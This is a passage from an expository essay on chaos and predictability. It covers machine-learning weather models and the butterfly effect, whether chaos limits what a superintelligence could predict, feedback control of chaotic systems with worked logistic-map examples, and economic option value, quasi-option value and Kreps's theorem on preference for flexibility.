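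Machine-learning models have recently raised doubts about the limit. They learn from decades of reconstructed past weather, and their forecasts now rival the best physics-based ones. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) took 732 forecasts for 2020 from one of these models, GraphCast. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed and repeatedly adjusted its starting state to reduce the error. At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86 per cent less error than the originals. For 61 of the starting times, they adjusted the forecasts over 32 days, and predictions of the large-scale pressure pattern stayed useful for 27.5 days.

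These were *hindcasts*, because the adjustments relied on the weather that the model was supposed to predict. Nobody knows how to find such starting states in advance. Still, if the two-week limit is real, no starting state should produce a good forecast after a month, so the existence of these states needs explaining.

One explanation is that the adjustments partly cancelled out GraphCast's mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to a different model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21 per cent, on the fourth day, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast on the same day. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), Vonich and Hakim left the starting states alone and adjusted GraphCast itself for each forecast. This reduced the error over ten days by 76 per cent, compared with 79 per cent from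 adjusting the starting state. A forecast can therefore improve this much without better information about the atmosphere, and Vonich and Hakim now regard their 30-day result as less certain evidence of a longer limit.

Another reason for doubt is that these models seem to lack the butterfly effect. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found that tiny errors grew only slowly in Pangu-Weather. Their 2026 study covered six machine-learning models, and none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed rapid early error growth, but it came from numerical noise, and in two models it vanished when the researchers ran them on a different kind of processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four probabilistic models also reproduce the rapid early growth poorly.

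*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out small, fast processes. Pangu-Weather comes in versions that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. As the step became shorter, tiny errors began to grow much as they do in ICON, and forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days, down from 9.3. This comparison alone isn't decisive, because the one-hour version takes 24 steps a day and so has more chances to compound its errors.

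A simpler experiment by Hassanzadeh and colleagues helps separate the two explanations. They trained networks on an artificial system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables never showed the butterfly effect, even with the shortest step. Networks given all the variables at the shortest step did show something like it, and their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks given only the slow variables at the longest step. It seems a model can learn the average influence of small processes without reproducing the rapid growth of their errors.

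This makes machine-learning models good forecasters but unreliable evidence about the limit of prediction. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather less than theory assumes, in which case GraphCast's slow error growth would be realistic. Selz and Craig trust the physics-based models more on this question. Their view looks better supported, particularly after the November result, but a method that found good starting states before the weather happened would prove them wrong.

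### Whether chaos puts a ceiling on intelligence

If nobody can predict a chaotic system for long, a very intelligent agent can't either. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use this to argue that some skills have a low ceiling. By a superintelligence they mean something with unlimited ability to think and compute that still has to obey the laws of physics. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

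1. To pursue a goal reliably, an agent must predict what its actions will lead to.
2. In a chaotic system, any initial uncertainty grows exponentially.
3. No agent can eliminate all uncertainty about the present state.
4. Beyond some horizon, therefore, no agent can predict the system in detail, and greater intelligence extends that horizon only a little.
5. Some of the systems that people care about are chaotic, such as the weather and possibly parts of human behaviour.
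6. So in those areas, even unlimited intelligence gives limited skill.

AI Impacts illustrates the conclusion with three games. Most people already play noughts and crosses perfectly. Computers have shown that it is possible to play chess much better than humans do. In pinball, nobody can plan the next shot once the ball is bouncing between the discs.

Heninger raises the objection that some people are far better at pinball than others, which would be strange if the game were beyond prediction. More generally, chaos limits humans as much as machines, and humans have still built cities and cured diseases. The argument still holds if it concerns particular predictions, such as where the ball will be after 20 bounces. But it doesn't show that a superintelligence would be only slightly more capable than people overall. That would require people to be close to the best possible level in most of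 the skills that matter, and chaos doesn't imply that they are.

Heninger's answer about pinball also weakens the first premise. Professional players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that earns many points and returns the ball to the flippers. They mostly avoid the part of the table where the ball moves chaotically. An agent with a choice of routes can also avoid chaotic ones, and greater intelligence may help it find routes that depend on fewer unpredictable events.

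An agent can also change the system. City planners try to keep traffic flowing smoothly, partly to avoid chaotic patterns, and frequent small corrections can hold some chaotic systems steady without a long-range forecast. The first premise is therefore true only of plans that leave a chaotic system to run on its own for longer than its prediction horizon. Chaos does make those plans hopeless, including any scheme that relies on one odd remark to set off a year-long chain of events.

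Averages can be predictable even when details are not. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but the average July rainfall is easy to estimate, and an insurer or a farmer may need only the average. Heninger and Johnson accept that averages are predictable in simple chaotic systems, but add that in some systems the averages also shift unpredictably or depend on how the system started, and then statistical forecasts fail too.

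Human behaviour is the hardest case to judge, because we don't yet know whether chaos among neurons makes important decisions unpredictable. AI Impacts estimates that wherever the brain's activity is chaotic, even the best possible copy would stop matching the original within about a second. If so, a superintelligence couldn't manipulate someone by testing thousands of remarks on an exact simulation of them. But people predict each other every day without simulating neurons. A shopkeeper, for example, can predict that customers will buy more at a lower price.

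Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman similarly suggest that intelligence matters less in jobs with long horizons, where detailed prediction is impossible and people rely on heuristics. As evidence, they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive scores than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people using narrow AI systems could compete with a superintelligence.

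AI Impacts doubts this. The same data would appear if leaders needed other qualities, such as charisma, and had to trade some intelligence for them. Finding good heuristics for an unpredictable world is also difficult, so a more intelligent agent may be better at it. And a small advantage can be enough to win a contest. A player who can predict eight bounces will probably beat one who can predict four, even though both are far from omniscient.

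## Controlling a chaotic system with feedback

An agent that can act repeatedly on a chaotic system doesn't need to predict the system's distant future. It needs to predict roughly what the next step will bring and measure the result before the error has grown much. *Feedback control* means repeatedly measuring a system and correcting it. People balance a broom on one palm this way. A small tilt grows exponentially, as small errors do in a chaotic system, but people can correct it without predicting where the broom will be in a minute.

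### The Ott-Grebogi-Yorke method

A chaotic system never settles into a repeating cycle, but it usually contains infinitely many cycles that it could follow. These cycles, called *periodic orbits*, are unstable. If the system started exactly on one, it would stay there, but the slightest deviation grows. Left alone, the system passes close to one orbit, roughly follows it for a while, then drifts away and comes close to another.

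*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) turned this into a method of control. The operator finds some of the short periodic orbits, picks the one that gives the best performance, and waits until the system comes near it. The operator then makes a small correction at each step to an adjustable setting, such as a voltage or a magnetic field. The corrections can be small because the orbit already exists, and the operator only has to keep the system on it.

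Chaos can be useful because it lets an operator use small corrections to choose among many cycles and switch between them later. In a system with a single stable cycle, small corrections change that cycle only slightly, so the operator is more or less stuck with it. Ott and Spano (1995) describe it as a paradox that extreme sensitivity prevents long-range prediction yet permits control with tiny pushes.

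### A worked example

The *logistic map* is one of the simplest chaotic systems. Its state is a single number $x$ between 0 and 1, and each step replaces it according to

$$x_{n+1}=r\,x_n(1-x_n).$$

*The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000) works through the case $r=3.8$, in which $x$ wanders erratically between about 0.18 and 0.95. The simplest periodic orbit is the fixed point $x^*=1-1/r\approx0.737$, which the map sends to itself. The slope of the map there is $2-r=-1.8$, so each step multiplies a small deviation by 1.8 and moves it to the other side of the fixed point. If $x$ starts at 0.740, its next values are 0.731, 0.747, 0.718, 0.769, 0.675 and 0.834, and two steps later it is at 0.947.

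Now suppose the operator can adjust $r$ slightly before each step. Since $x^*(1-x^*)\approx0.194$, raising $r$ by a small amount $\delta r$ raises the next value by about $0.194\,\delta r$. Near the fixed point,

$$x_{n+1}-x^*\approx-1.8\,(x_n-x^*)+0.194\,\delta r_n.$$

The operator wants the left-hand side to be zero, which requires

$$\delta r_n\approx9.28\,(x_n-x^*).$$

At 0.740, the deviation from the fixed point is about 0.0032, so the operator raises $r$ from 3.8 to 3.829. The next value is within 0.0001 of the fixed point, and later corrections are tiny.

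If the operator can change $r$ by at most 0.05, this works only for deviations below $0.05/9.28\approx0.0054$. When the deviation is larger, the operator leaves $r$ at 3.8 and waits. If the map visited every part of its range equally often, it would land in this window on about 1.4 per cent of steps, so the average wait would be about 70 steps. The map actually visits some parts more often than others, but halving the permitted correction still roughly doubles the wait.

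Waiting times follow an exponential distribution, so about one wait in twenty is more than three times the average. In systems with more variables, the wait also tends to grow faster as the limit on corrections shrinks. Ott and colleagues derived a formula for this and tested it on the two-variable Hénon map. According to their formula, cutting the largest permitted correction to a tenth of its size makes the average wait about 15 times longer. Their simulations followed the general trend, with noticeable scatter.

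Noise does little harm until it can push the system out of the window in a single step. If random disturbances to $x$ never exceed 0.005, the operator in this example never loses control. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.002, one pushes $x$ out of the window about every 140 steps, and the operator has to wait for it to return. These waits average 70 steps, so the operator is in control about two-thirds of the time. Halving the standard deviation to 0.001 reduces escapes to about one every 14 million steps.

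The operator needs three numbers to hold $x$ at 0.737: the position of the fixed point, the slope there, and how strongly $r$ affects the next value. A chapter of Caltech course notes, also called *Controlling Chaos*, explains how to get all three from measurements, without any equations. The operator records the system and looks for moments when it nearly repeats itself, which reveal a periodic orbit. Fitting a straight line to the steps that start near this orbit gives the slope. The operator then changes the adjustable parameter a little and repeats the fit to see how far the orbit moves.

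### The first laboratory test

William Ditto, S. N. Rauseo and Mark Spano tried the method in 1990 on a strip of magnetic metal 10 cm long, 3 mm wide and 0.025 mm thick, clamped upright at its base. The strip's stiffness depends strongly on the magnetic field around it. A field oscillating at 0.85 cycles per second made the strip bend back and forth chaotically. A light sensor measured its position once per cycle, and the experimenters made corrections by adjusting a steady field added to the oscillating one.

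Boccaletti and colleagues report that the experimenters held the strip on an orbit that repeats every cycle. They kept it there for more than 200,000 cycles, about 64 hours, with corrections of at most 9 per cent. They also held it on an orbit that repeats every two cycles, and could switch between the two at will. They had no equations for the strip, and the method worked even though noisy measurements made the estimated slope and orbit slightly wrong.

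The strip was easy to control in some ways, because it moved slowly and its motion involved few variables. The computer needed only about a thousandth of a cycle to work out each correction. Later experiments with lasers, electronic circuits and chemical reactions often used cruder corrections, sometimes large enough to distort the orbit. In a diode circuit, corrections of about 0.5 per cent were enough for short orbits, but long orbits needed about 10 per cent.

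An experiment on heart muscle compared feedback with stimulation at a fixed period. When a spontaneous beat was late, the experimenters forced one with an electrical pulse, which was too large to count as a small correction. They timed each pulse by analysing the preceding beats, with a method like that of Ott and colleagues. According to the Caltech notes, stimulating the muscle at the expected period did not make it beat regularly. The pulses therefore had to respond to what the muscle was doing.

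### Reaching a distant state with a small push

Waiting for the system to approach the chosen orbit can take far too long. *Targeting* shortens the wait by using the system's sensitivity. A small push now makes a large difference later, so the operator looks for one that will bring the system near the orbit.

How long this takes depends on the same logarithm as the prediction horizon, with the size of the push in place of the initial error. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give the logistic map at $r\approx3.78$ a Lyapunov exponent of 0.41, and its range there is about 0.75 wide. The difference that a push of 0.001 makes grows to the width of the range in about

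$$\frac{1}{0.41}\ln\frac{0.75}{0.001}\approx16\ \text{steps}.$$

A push of one millionth takes about 33 steps. The operator can reach almost any part of the range by choosing among pushes of this size or smaller.

*Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992) describes a system that would typically take $10^{10}$ units of time to come near the target by itself, but took only about 10 with targeting. Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues (1992) reported the first laboratory demonstration of targeting in *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the ‘‘butterfly effect’’) to direct trajectories*. Targeting is also useful in space, where the combined gravity of several bodies can make a spacecraft's path chaotic. *Using chaos to guide a spacecraft to the Moon* (2000) describes how NASA sent ISEE-3 towards a comet with small corrections that used little fuel.

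Targeting requires a short forecast, and errors in it grow as fast as the effect of the push. The operator must therefore know the system's present state with an error smaller than the push, or make further corrections on the way. *Using chaos to direct trajectories to targets* (1990) reports that the method still works with a small amount of noise or small errors in the model.

Small pushes can also change a system's final state. Boccaletti and colleagues describe a system with two possible final states, each reached from about half of all starting points. Because the boundary between the two sets is a fractal, a great many points lie close to it. The operator simulates a grid of 100 by 100 starting points and stores the paths that lead to the better final state. Whenever the real system comes near a stored path, the operator makes a small correction to put it on that path. Corrections of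 at most 0.01 to a parameter whose normal value is 1.32 raised the share of starting points that lead to the better state from about 50 to about 70 per cent.

If the boundary had been smooth, such small corrections could have changed the outcome for only about one starting point in a hundred. Even with a fractal boundary, they can't move a system out of the wrong region once it is deep inside.

### How much information control needs

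The minimum information that feedback needs about the state at each step can be calculated exactly. Suppose an operator knows that the deviation from a fixed point lies somewhere in an interval of width $w$. After one step of the logistic map, the interval is $1.8w$ wide. From a message of $R$ bits, the operator can learn which of $2^R$ equal parts of the interval contains the state. The uncertainty shrinks over time only if $2^R$ is greater than 1.8, so $R$ must exceed $\log_2 1.8\approx0.85$ bits per step.

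The *data-rate theorem* generalises this to systems with several variables. Near a fixed point, deviations in some directions grow and deviations in others shrink. If $\lambda_i$ is the factor by which one step multiplies a deviation in direction $i$, feedback can bring the system to the fixed point and keep it there only if

$$R>\sum_{|\lambda_i|>1}\log_2|\lambda_i|.$$

Directions in which deviations shrink add nothing to the minimum rate. Nair, Evans and colleagues (2004) proved this in *Topological Feedback Entropy and Nonlinear Stabilization* for nonlinear systems that start close enough to the fixed point. They also proved that any rate above the minimum is enough, given a suitable way of encoding the measurements. The rate is an average, so six bits every seven steps would be enough for the logistic map, since $1.8^7\approx61$ and six bits can distinguish 64 cases. Five bits every six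 steps would be slightly too few, since $1.8^6\approx34$ and five bits can distinguish only 32.

The theorem assumes that the sensor measures the whole state, that messages arrive without errors, that the system changes smoothly and without outside disturbances, and that the operator's actions can influence every direction. Pinball meets few of these conditions but is a helpful analogy. Each bounce multiplies an error at least fivefold, so a player who could nudge the ball at every bounce would need at least $\log_2 5\approx2.3$ bits of information per bounce to keep it on a chosen path.

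To forecast 20 bounces, the player's first measurement must be about 46 bits (14 decimal digits) more precise than the final prediction needs to be. No instrument can measure that precisely. Feedback over the same 20 bounces also uses 46 bits, but it collects them from crude measurements at 2.3 bits per bounce, so an operator can steer a system that nobody can forecast that far ahead.

When a system is noisy, keeping it close to its target takes more information. Gupta and Murray's *Lecture Summary* gives a bound for linear systems with disturbances of limited size. In a system with one variable and a growth factor of 1.8, one bit per step can at best keep the deviation within 10 times the largest disturbance. Two bits per step lower that limit to 1.8 times the largest disturbance. A rate just above the minimum therefore stops the deviation from growing without limit but leaves the system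 moving around a good deal.

Touchette and Lloyd simulated the Ott-Grebogi-Yorke method with a sensor that reported only which small interval contained $x$. They followed about 10,000 runs for each of four fixed points. The ratio of the width of the region in which the controller could hold $x$ to the width of the sensor's interval was always at least the map's average growth factor, as their theory requires, and usually not much more. When they switched the controller off after 100 steps, the chaos returned at once. The controller had to keep measuring because its corrections had not made the system more stable.

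*Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* shows that a controller that measures nothing can't control a chaotic system and only disturbs it. This result assumes that the system stays chaotic whatever the controller does. When that assumption fails, a push chosen in advance can work. Boccaletti and colleagues mention several experiments in which a weak, regular oscillation with the right frequency made chaotic motion periodic.

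### An agent in a changing chaotic environment

So far the system's rules have stayed the same, so the operator could learn them once. In *Prediction and Adaptation in an Evolving Chaotic Environment*, Hübler and Pines (1993) simulated an agent whose environment is a noisy logistic map with a slowly drifting parameter. The agent fits a curve to its recent observations and tries to predict the next states.

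The agent has to choose how many past observations to use. Using more reduces the effect of noise on the fit, but if it uses too many, some of the data will be out of date. The best number of observations is proportional to the noise level divided by the rate of drift. The best number of model parameters also falls as the environment changes faster. In one run, the agent used its last 100 observations. When the map's parameter jumped from 4.0 to 3.5, the prediction error rose sharply and took about 100 steps to return to its earlier level. By then, the old data had dropped out.

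When an agent only watches a chaotic environment, its prediction error grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead. Hübler and Pines also let the agent push the environment along a path it chooses. At each step, the agent adds a force equal to the difference between the next state it wants and the next state its model predicts from the current target state. If this works, the agent can predict the environment because it knows what it is making the environment do, and its error stays bounded however far ahead it looks.

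This differs from the Ott-Grebogi-Yorke method in two ways. First, the agent calculates the force from the environment's intended state, not its measured state, so the force doesn't correct deviations. They have to die out by themselves, and whether they do depends on the path the agent chooses. Second, the force can be large. In one run, the map's parameter was 4 and the agent aimed for a constant state of about 0.615. Holding the map there takes a constant push of about $-0.33$, a third of the map's range. In the earlier example, the largest permitted change to $r$ moved $x$ by only about 0.01.

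An agent that succeeds in holding its environment in one state stops observing the others, so its model of them gets worse. Hübler and Pines found that a constant target could produce larger errors than a chaotic one, because a chaotic target moves the environment through its whole range of states and gives the agent data on all of them. They suggest that this also helps the agent cope with sudden changes in the noise level.

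When two such agents shared an environment, the arrangement that lasted longest was one agent controlling it while the other only watched and predicted. When both tried to control it, the one with the more complicated target usually won. Hübler and Pines compare this to stock trading and war, which goes well beyond what a one-variable map can support. Their model also leaves out the resources needed for computation and control, so it can't show when a push of a third of the range would be worth making.

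### What control requires

Feedback requires measurements that arrive in time. If each step multiplies deviations by 1.8, a correction that arrives five steps late has to offset a deviation 19 times as large. Delay made lasers hard to control, because their output can fluctuate faster than a computer can calculate a correction. One group controlled a laser with a simple circuit that gave it kicks proportional to the difference between its output and a reference level.

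The operator also needs a way to influence the system. One adjustable parameter can be enough even when deviations grow in many directions, but according to the Caltech notes, it must have some effect on all of them. Meteorologists measure the atmosphere all the time, but nobody can nudge it precisely enough, in enough places, to hold the weather on a chosen course. The data-rate theorem suggests how demanding that would be, since a system with a thousand directions that each grow by a factor of 1.8 per step needs at least about 850 bits of information per step. In 2000, Boccaletti and colleagues still regarded the control of spatial patterns, such as turbulence, as an open question.

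Even a good control parameter can't produce every state the operator might want. For example, small changes to $r$ around 3.8 can't hold the logistic map at 0.5, because at $r=3.8$ the map sends 0.5 to 0.95. Holding it there would require lowering $r$ to 2, which replaces the chaotic system with a different one.

The third requirement is local knowledge of how the system behaves near the chosen orbit and how it responds to small corrections there. Flake, Sun and Lee (1993), in *Exploiting Chaos to Control the Future*, object that the Ott-Grebogi-Yorke method needs considerable knowledge of this kind, and propose training a neural network to find the fixed point and steer towards it. But the network also needs data to learn from. The experimenters had plenty because the magnetic strip passed near the same orbit again and again. A war or a career doesn't return to nearly the same state hundreds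 of times, so the people in it have little chance to learn what a small correction would do.

Waiting for a good moment is also safe only if the system can't do lasting harm in the meantime. The logistic map can move through its whole range for 70 steps, or 700, and will still come back to the fixed point. A patient whose heart has lost its rhythm can't wait that long, and an agent whose environment contains dead ends may enter one before it can take control.

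## What an open option is worth

An agent that can't predict its environment or steer it back on course can still avoid committing too early. It can take a route that leaves several ways forward, or put off a decision until it knows more. Both usually mean giving something up, so the agent needs some idea of what an open option is worth.

### Choosing after learning

*Option value* is the expected value of choosing after learning, minus the value of the best choice made now. If $\theta$ stands for what the agent will learn, and $u(a,\theta)$ for how well action $a$ then turns out,

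$$\text{option value}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a u(a,\theta)\Big]-\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[u(a,\theta)\big].$$

In the first term, the agent picks the best action for each value of $\theta$ it might learn, while in the second it has to pick one action for all of them. The difference is never negative, because an agent that has learned $\theta$ can still do what it would have done without knowing it. The difference is zero if the same action is best for every value of $\theta$.

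The option value for the traveller choosing between the mountain road and the junction town is $0.936-0.6=0.336$. We can see what this value depends on by changing the story slightly.

Options that always fail together are worth no more than one of them, so the option value disappears if the town's three roads always open and close together. If a single storm determines whether all three roads are open half the time, and the roads are independent the other half, the chance of success is 0.768.

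The option value also disappears if the traveller must choose a road before seeing any of them. Seeing one road first raises the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.84, since a traveller who finds that road closed can take another without seeing it. Seeing two raises it to 0.936. Seeing the third as well doesn't raise it further, because a traveller who finds the first two closed will take the third whatever its condition.

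Each extra road adds less than the one before. A second road adds 0.24 to the chance of success, a third 0.096 and a fourth 0.038. Extra options also add little when one is already nearly certain to work. If the mountain road were open with probability 0.9, the town would offer a chance of success only 0.036 higher.

Suppose arriving is worth 100 and the detour through the town subtracts a fixed amount, whether or not a road is open. Going through the town is then worth 93.6 minus that amount, and taking the mountain road is worth 60. The detour is better than the mountain road only if the amount subtracted is less than 33.6.

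### A factory that can wait

The standard example in economics comes from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm can spend 1,600 to build a factory that will make one widget a year for ever, at no further cost. A widget sells for 200 now. From next year the price will be either 300 or 100 for ever, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10 per cent, and the firm can't get its money back once it has built the factory.

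Siddiqui, in *TIØ 1*, a set of lecture slides, works through these numbers. The expected price is always 200, so building now is worth

$$-1600+200+\frac{200}{0.1}=600.$$

The usual rule in business is to invest if the expected gain, discounted to the present, is positive, and by that rule the firm should build. But it could also wait a year and build only if the price rises, which is worth

$$\frac12\left(-\frac{1600}{1.1}+\frac{300}{0.1}\right)\approx773.$$

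Waiting is therefore better by about 173. If the price falls, a factory that cost 1,600 is worth only 1,100 next year, and avoiding an even chance of that loss is worth 227 today. Paying for the factory a year later saves another 145, but the firm gives up the first widget, worth 200.

A wider spread of prices with the same average makes waiting more valuable.

| Price from next year on | Building now | Waiting a year, then building if it pays |
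|---|---|---|
| 200 for certain | 600 | 545 |
| 250 or 150 | 600 | 545 |
| 300 or 100 | 600 | 773 |
| 350 or 50 | 600 | 1,023 |

In the second row the price is uncertain, but the factory pays for itself even at 150. The firm would build whatever it learned, so it gains nothing by waiting. With these costs, waiting is better only if the price can move by more than about 65 in either direction.

Whether a firm should wait to build a factory depends on how far the price might fall, not on how far it might rise. Suppose the price will either rise or fall by half. A firm that can only build now should do so if the current price is above 145, but one that can wait should build now only if the price is above 249. Making the possible rise larger doesn't change the second figure, because after a rise the firm would own a factory whether it had built immediately or waited. Siddiqui calls this the *bad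 news principle* and traces it to a 1983 paper by Ben Bernanke.

Pindyck (1990) points out in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that waiting has this value only if the investment is irreversible and the firm can delay it. If the firm could sell the factory back for 1,600 next year, building now would be worth 827, more than waiting. If instead there were a one-in-four chance that a rival would take over the market in the meantime, waiting would be worth only 580, so the firm should build at once.

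A firm can also keep options open by making a smaller commitment now. In another of Siddiqui's examples, a power company needs 100 megawatts of new capacity this year and another 100 next year. One large coal plant would commit the company to coal for both years' capacity and cost $579 million in all, including fuel. Two small oil plants would cost $611 million. But if the company builds one oil plant now and chooses the second plant after seeing which way the oil price moves, the expected cost is $555 million.

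### Quasi-option value

Environmental economists reached a similar idea twenty years before Dixit and Pindyck's book. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows what it is worth undisturbed. A government can flood a preserved valley later, but it can't restore a flooded one. Analysts commonly replaced the uncertain future benefits with their averages and compared the totals, as Fisher admits he did too in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). This method leaves out what the government may learn before it decides again, which makes development look better than it is.

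Arrow and Fisher called the missing amount *quasi-option value*. It is the value of preserving the valley now if the government will learn more before its next decision, minus the value of preserving it now if the government won't. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) describes it as a notional tax on development that corrects the analysts' mistake.

Fisher argued that quasi-option value was the same quantity as Dixit and Pindyck's option value. Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that the two differ, and Traeger worked out how they are related in general in *What's the Option?* (2013). Quasi-option value measures what learning adds to the value of a delay, taking the delay as given. Dixit and Pindyck's option value measures how much the agent gains from being able to delay, compared with the best it could do if it had to act now or never.

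If the firm learns while it waits, waiting to build the factory is worth 773. If it learns nothing, its best choice after waiting is still to build next year, which is worth 545. The quasi-option value is the difference, about 227. Dixit and Pindyck's value is about 173, which is lower by 55 because it includes the cost of starting a year late.

The traveller's detour separates the two measures even more clearly.

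| Cost of the detour | Quasi-option value | Dixit and Pindyck's value | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.6 | 33.6 | Town |
| 20 | 33.6 | 13.6 | Town |
| 40 | 33.6 | 0 | Mountain |

A positive quasi-option value is therefore not enough to justify waiting. Fisher and Hanemann make this point against a critic who had confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of preservation. The net benefit can be negative even though quasi-option value never is, and in that case immediate development is right despite being irreversible. A positive Dixit-Pindyck value does mean the agent should wait. If that value is zero, Traeger notes, the agent still has to check whether the project is worth doing at all.

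The argument so far assumes that information arrives whether or not the agent acts. When the agent can learn only by acting, the argument favours taking some action early. Fisher and Hanemann's example is oil off the coast of California, where a company may have to drill to find out whether there is enough to sell. Even then, a few exploratory wells may be enough. Fisher and Hanemann think such cases are less common in conservation, where the main uncertainty is usually what the wild land is worth. Biologists, for example, can study the plants in a forest without anyone cutting it down.

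### When learning doesn't favour caution

When an agent expects to learn more later, its best first choice tends to be more flexible. This is called the *irreversibility effect*. It always holds when the choice is all or nothing, as with the factory, and information arrives regardless of what the agent does, because learning then raises the value of waiting without changing the value of committing.

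The effect of better information is harder to predict when an agent can commit by degrees. Larry Epstein gave a condition for this case in 1980. Let $x$ be the size of the first commitment, and let $J(x,\pi)$ be the most the agent can expect afterwards if its beliefs are then $\pi$. If the slope $\partial J/\partial x$ is a concave function of $\pi$, better information later never makes the best $x$ larger, and if the slope is convex, it never makes the best $x$ smaller. Better information spreads the agent's possible later beliefs further apart without changing their average. In the concave case, averaging the slope over a wider spread gives a lower result, so the agent expects to gain less from committing a little more. If the slope is neither concave nor convex, the condition doesn't determine whether better information raises or lowers the best $x$.

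Saving is Epstein's best-known counterexample. It is the flexible choice because money saved can still be spent later. Suppose someone has 100 to live on for three periods. Savings from the first period earn no interest, while savings from the second either quadruple or shrink to a quarter, with equal probability. Suppose also that consuming $c$ in any period has value $-1/c$, so that a lean period does a lot of harm. The best plan is to save 71.1 in the first period if the person must decide how much to save in the second without knowing the return, but only 70.3 if they will learn the return before deciding. Knowing the return lets them divide their money better between the last two periods, and because they prefer even consumption, they use part of that gain to consume more in the first.

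Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, consider such exceptions rather special. This one depends on the person caring a great deal about evenness between periods, and it disappears if they care mainly about the total. Narain and colleagues also reinterpret another of Epstein's examples, in which a firm buys machinery before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. Epstein concluded that the effect had failed because learning can make the firm buy either more machinery or less. Narain and colleagues reply that the amount of machinery that gives the most flexibility also varies. A firm can produce a wider range of outputs with few machines if workers can easily replace machines, and with many machines if they can't. The effect holds when flexibility is measured this way, but an agent then has to work out which choice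 is flexible before it can follow the advice to stay flexible.

Sometimes every choice closes off an option. Suppose a factory owner can install a filter for 60, with no resale value, against a pollutant that is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and scientists will know which in a year. If the pollutant is harmful, a year of unfiltered emissions does lasting damage worth $D$. Waiting to install the filter until the pollutant is known to be harmful costs $\tfrac12(60+D)$ on average. Ignoring interest, that is cheaper than installing it now only if $D$ is less than 60.

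Climate policy also involves two kinds of irreversibility, since greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time and money spent on new power plants is hard to recover. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, modelled a pollutant whose accumulated amount fluctuates at random. When the fluctuations were small, the two kinds of irreversibility favoured opposite policies and there was no simple rule. When they were large enough, it was best to cut emissions immediately. Pindyck had earlier found that more uncertainty was a reason to delay, in a model where the uncertainty was about how much harm a given amount of pollution does. Policymakers who want to keep their options open therefore have to compare what they could lose by acting now with what they could lose by waiting.

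### Kreps's theorem

The examples so far start from known probabilities and payoffs. In 1979, David Kreps started instead from an agent's choices between *menus*, which are sets of options from which the agent will choose later. A diner who books a week ahead may strictly prefer a restaurant that serves both fish and steak to one that serves only whichever they prefer. Under ordinary choice theory, the diner should be indifferent between the two restaurants, because a menu is as good as the best option on it.

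Kreps assumed that there are finitely many options and that the agent's ranking of menus meets three conditions:

1. The agent can compare any two menus, and its comparisons are consistent. If it likes $A$ at least as much as $B$, and $B$ at least as much as $C$, it likes $A$ at least as much as $C$.
2. A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it.
3. If adding the options in $B$ to menu $A$ makes no difference, adding them still makes no difference after $A$ has been enlarged with other options.

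Kreps proved that a ranking meets these conditions exactly when some set of possible future tastes $S$, with probabilities $\mu(s)$ and utilities $U_s$, reproduces it through the formula

$$V(A)=\sum_{s\in S}\mu(s)\,\max_{a\in A}U_s(a).$$

A menu's value is then the expected value of whichever item on it the agent turns out to like best. Suppose the diner is equally likely to be in either of two moods. In one, fish is worth 4 and steak 1. In the other, fish is worth 1 and steak 3. A menu with only fish is worth 2.5, one with only steak is worth 2, and one with both is worth 3.5.

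The theorem shows that an agent whose choices meet the three conditions acts as if it were uncertain about its future tastes. It doesn't show that the agent thinks this way. The second condition assumes that larger menus are never worse, so the theorem doesn't establish it.

An agent's choices between menus also don't reveal the probabilities it assigns to its future tastes, as Sadowski (2013) explains in *Contingent preference for flexibility*. A taste with probability 0.5 that gives an option a utility of 10 adds as much to the menu's value as a taste with probability 0.1 that gives it a utility of 50. An observer therefore can't tell whether the agent expects to want the option or thinks that unlikely but would want it very badly.

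Sadowski shows that further data can separate how likely an agent thinks a situation is from how much the agent values an option in that situation. Suppose a shopkeeper signs a contract today for tomorrow's delivery, and the choices it offers depend on whether a published index of consumer confidence turns out high or low, which are equally likely. If the shopkeeper values a small improvement in the large-order option when confidence is high as much as one three times as big when confidence is low, they must think strong demand is three times as likely when confidence is high. This assumes that the index affects only how likely strong demand is, and not how much a large order is worth when demand is strong.

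### When fewer options are better

Kreps's second condition may not hold when an unwanted option is hard to ignore, when other people react to it, or when considering it takes effort. Otherwise the condition seems hard to dispute, since an agent can ignore any option it doesn't want.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, say that an agent has a *preference for commitment* if it strictly prefers some part of a menu to the whole menu. In their model, each option has a considered value $u$ and a temptation value $v$, and a menu is worth

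$$\max_{a\in A}\big[u(a)+v(a)\big]-\max_{b\in A}v(b).$$

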